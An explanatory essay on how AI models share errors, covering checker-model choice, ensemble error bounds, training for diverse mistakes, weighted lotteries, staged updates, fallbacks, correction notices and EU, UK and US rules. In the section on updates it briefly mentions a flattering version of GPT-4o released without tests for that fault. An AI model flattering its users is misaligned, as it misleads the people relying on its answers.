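### Should the second model be more accurate or more different?

Suppose a company uses model A, which is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and wants a second model to check it. Model B is wrong on 80 questions, including 60 that A also gets wrong. Model C is wrong on 120, including 30 that A also gets wrong. Whenever the models disagree, an employee looks up the answer.

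| Pair | Second model's errors | Both wrong | The two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 60 (6%) | 60 |
| A and C | 120 | 30 (3%) | 160 |

The less accurate model is the better checker because it halves the number of mistakes that nobody notices, but staff have to look up 160 answers instead of 60. If the company can't have staff check answers, it should use B alone, which is wrong on 8% of questions. The best choice therefore depends on both the models and what happens when they disagree.

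Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that choosing the most accurate models is best when their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a weaker model can add more than a stronger one. In one of their examples, a group of GPT models averaging 81% accuracy got a medical question wrong because nearly all of them made the same error, while a mixed group averaging 72% got it right. This is only one question, but their selection method, which accounts for overlap between models, also did better than picking the most accurate models on three test datasets.

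They also calculated how well an unlimited number of models could do. In their model of correlated errors, each AI model's success on a question depends on a hidden score, and ρ is the correlation between any two models' scores. Even the best way of combining the answers leaves an error rate of:

lowest possible error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(single model's error rate) / √ρ)

Φ turns a number into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the error rate can't fall below about 12%. Reducing ρ to 0.2 would lower this limit to about 3%.

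### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers could also try to make models differ during training. *Monoculture Robust Learning* studies whether someone with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. If five models were trained on separate data and each had a 10% chance of misjudging a particular applicant, all five would misjudge that applicant with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, compared with 10% for five copies of one model.

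The remedy depends on why a model misjudges an applicant. If the mistake comes from an unlucky random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training, retraining with another seed may correct it. But if the dataset contains nobody like the applicant, retraining with any seed is likely to produce the same mistake.

The paper's guarantee covers training methods that are "pointwise replicable". This means that if someone uses the same seed on two different samples of data, the two resulting models give the same verdict on any particular person with probability at least 1 − ρ. (This ρ is unrelated to the correlation above.) Let q be the chance that a single model misjudges the person, and assume that it is below one half. If a developer trains k models on one dataset with fresh seeds, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ the dataset is good enough that:

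chance that all k models misjudge the person ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and k = 5, the limit is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, and it holds for at least 90% of possible datasets. That is far better than five copies of one model, but much weaker than the 1 in 100,000 for five separate datasets.

A method chosen for its consistency can still produce varied mistakes, because consistency here means that the outcome depends mostly on the seed and little on the sample. If most seeds lead to the right verdict, five fresh seeds are unlikely to all lead to the wrong one.

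The drawback is that the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/ρ², so a ρ of 0.01 could require thousands of times as much data as ordinary training. Collecting five separate datasets would take only five times as much. *Monoculture Robust Learning* therefore recommends separate data unless the developer needs a replicable method for another reason.

No training method can make up for information missing from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background. A random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody with that background, in which case every model trained on it may reject such applicants. A sample of 5,000 reduces that chance to 0.7%, but training more models on the original 1,000 doesn't reduce it.

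A shared foundation model adds another common source of error. Suppose half of all possible foundation models would never lead to a mistake about a particular applicant, while each version fine-tuned from the other half would have a 40% chance of misjudging that applicant. If five companies each start from a different foundation model, the probability that all five misjudge the applicant is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If they share one, the probability is half of 0.4⁵, or 0.5%, which is 16 times as high. Repeating the fine-tuning generally can't remove a weakness inherited from the foundation model.

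These are mathematical results about yes-or-no decisions, and the paper includes no experiments. The proofs do not cover chat assistants, which write free text and are trained on enormous datasets.

### Lotteries for scarce places

Decision-makers who share a model can still reach different decisions about the same person if they leave part of the decision to chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose lotteries in which people with stronger claims get better chances. Like Creel and Hellman, they worry about people whom every decision-maker rejects. They also argue that always choosing the highest score treats the scores as more certain than they are.

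A full lottery would sometimes pass over an outstanding candidate, so they also consider a partial one. Suppose an employer has 200 applicants for 50 interviews. The 25 with the highest scores get interviews directly, and the next 50 enter a weighted lottery for the other 25. Someone ranked 60th would never get an interview under a strict ranking. With roughly even odds in each lottery, that person's chance of getting no interview from any of ten such employers is about 1 in 1,000.

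This works only if the employers hold separate draws. If a screening company drew once and sent the same result to every client, every client would again reject the same people. The lottery also doesn't help the person ranked 76th, and the people ranked 26th to 50th lose interviews that a strict ranking would have guaranteed them.

In one simulation, Jain and colleagues found that a partial lottery reduced the expected success rate of those chosen by about 2% and cut the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%. They also tested partial lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time, and allocating half the places by partial lottery lowered this by 0.8%.

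The loss was smaller still when the lottery focused on people with unstable predictions. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on different parts of the data. They gave places directly to people whom all 11 selected and held a lottery among those on whom the versions disagreed. For one type of model, the lottery decided 32% of the places and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%.

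Hedden and Raghavan's objection that jobs should go to the best applicants is much stronger when one applicant is clearly better than when the score doesn't distinguish between them. Few people would accept a lottery to decide whether a medicine goes to a patient with a 99% chance of survival or one with a 1% chance. Jain and colleagues also rule out lotteries in criminal trials, where each defendant is entitled to a judgment on the facts.

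### Versions, updates and fallbacks

An application's maker can often ask for a fixed, dated version of a model instead of whatever the developer currently offers. Updates then can't suddenly change the application, and the maker can test a new version before switching. But the application also keeps the old version's faults, and developers eventually retire old versions, which can force many customers to switch at about the same time.

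Developers can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few users first. Suppose an update causes one bad answer in every 10,000, and applications send the model 50 million requests a day. Releasing it to everyone would produce 5,000 bad answers on the first day, compared with 50 if it went to only 1% of traffic.

Staggering updates helps only if someone notices the problem before the next stage. If users report one bad answer in 100, then 50 bad answers would probably produce one report or none. A crash shows up within minutes, so staggering suits outages better than subtle errors. After a faulty update caused its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages and give customers more control over them. To catch subtle errors, the developer also needs tests aimed at the likely problem, which OpenAI lacked when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o.

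A fallback to a second developer protects against outages if the two developers' outages don't share a cause. Suppose each service is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from failures at a cloud company that both developers use, both are down at the same time for more than four hours a year.

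The second developer must also have enough capacity for everyone who switches. Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic had 40% of the market by spending in 2025. If all of that work moved to other developers during an outage, they would have to handle about two thirds more than usual. A company that needs its fallback to work during an outage may therefore have to reserve capacity and pay for it even when there is no outage.

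Companies also need to test the fallback on their real work, since instructions written for one model may work badly with another. One simple test is to send a small share of ordinary requests to the second model every day. If the fallback is people, they need practice. A hospital could have staff sort patients without AI for one shift a month, which would slow them down but show whether they can still do it.

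### Telling people which model failed

Disclosing which model an application uses would let a buyer avoid checking its output with a tool built on the same model. It would also help regulators find every product that a fault might affect. But a public list would help attackers find applications built on a weak model. One compromise is to tell business customers and regulators without publishing the list.

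Knowing which model each product uses helps, but it isn't enough to determine how independent two products are, because rival models share many errors. Gradient Institute recommends testing agreement between AI agents instead of trusting it. Kohli suggests calculating the effective number of judges for every panel and treating the panel's results with caution if that number is less than half the actual number. The calculation requires a set of questions with known answers, which many companies would have to build.

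Corrections need a separate way to reach the documents that contain a model's past answers. If a developer repairs a model that gave the wrong dose of a medicine, new answers improve at once, but the wrong dose stays in the patient notes and leaflets that the model has already helped to write. Wire services have the same problem, as their corrections often don't reach subscribers' copies because those copies have no link to the original.

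A useful correction notice would identify the affected model versions, the dates, and the kinds of request that triggered the fault. The developer could send it to every customer, and companies that resell the model would have to pass it on. Application makers could then search their records for affected answers and warn the people who received them. This works only if they have kept those records, and keeping them costs money and creates a privacy risk.

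Shared incident reports could reveal a pattern that no single company can see, such as unrelated insurers all undervaluing the same kind of injury. But companies have reason not to share these reports, which can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. Confidential reporting would reduce that problem but leave the public less informed.

The most direct approach is to measure the whole market. A regulator could put the same questions to the leading applications in a field every few months and publish how often most of them fail together. The regulator would need access to business products that aren't open to the public, and would have to change the questions regularly so that developers couldn't train on them.

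### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating shared faults at their source. It defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can designate other models as systemic risks, based partly on whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to them.

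Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against attack, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers must also tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. But the Act doesn't generally require an application's maker to tell customers which model it uses. Its definition of a serious incident also centres on grave harm, such as a death or major disruption to infrastructure, so thousands of small errors spread across many products might never qualify.

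Financial rules address dependence on suppliers more directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their technology suppliers, consider whether they rely too heavily on any one of them, and plan how to stop using those that support critical work. EU supervisors can also oversee suppliers that the whole sector depends on. Their first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks that use a model through one of those clouds get some indirect protection.

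Britain has had similar rules since January 2025. A supplier that the Treasury designates as critical must test its resilience and report major incidents to regulators and to the financial firms that use it. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

The United States has no federal law aimed at shared dependence on AI models. Federal regulators can examine companies that provide certain services to banks, but this power is limited to the banking sector. California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. Its law focuses on catastrophic risks, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary fault that appears in many applications.

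### A few developers or many?

One argument for concentration is quality. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it well, and having many developers might mean having worse models. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, the best applicants did better when firms used developers' latest models than when firms used a more varied set. If one model makes half as many mistakes as its rivals, spreading applications across all of them increases the total number of mistakes.

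Concentration also makes repairs and supervision easier. A developer that serves 1,000 applications can fix a fault for all of them at once and spread the cost of careful testing over many customers. A regulator with 20 expert inspectors can examine three developers much more closely than it could examine 60. These advantages depend on the developer wanting to find its faults and the regulator being able to make it fix them.

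In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam argues instead that a world in which almost everyone has access to many AI models is safer than one with a single extremely powerful AI, built by people whom everyone else has to trust. He still expects accidents and misuse in the world with many models. But he thinks some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from too much power in the hands of one person, group or government, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

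Other papers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that pursuing large autonomous systems tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite. The position paper *Model Plurality* warns that similar models could reinforce arbitrary biases and narrow the concepts people think with. It calls for variety at every stage of building and using AI, supported by economic incentives.

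Naam's historical argument is about political power and doesn't show that many models would make fewer shared mistakes. A market with three developers is also very different from his single all-powerful AI. But the argument does identify a problem that error rates don't measure, which is that a developer that most applications depend on can decide what those applications may do.

Whether it is better for applications to rely on one developer or several depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of releasing a model with a dangerous fault. With one developer, there is a 1% chance that every application has the fault. With ten equal developers whose faults are independent, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one releases such a model, but the fault would usually affect only a tenth of applications. The expected share of affected applications is 1% in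 both cases.

Having ten developers instead of one makes it much less likely that a payment system stops because every bank's software fails together, since nine banks in ten would usually keep working. But it raises the risk that a model helps one person make a biological weapon, because a single faulty model is enough and ten developers give ten chances for one to appear. Supporters of plurality and supporters of concentration may therefore both be right about the harms that worry them most.

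The example also assumes that the developers' faults are independent, but the tests of mixed panels suggest they are only partly independent. Ten developers who train on similar text and copy each other's methods would all need supervision, but they would not provide ten independent chances of a right answer. Public money for plurality would reduce correlated failure more if it funded models with different data or designs than if it funded another model of the usual kind.
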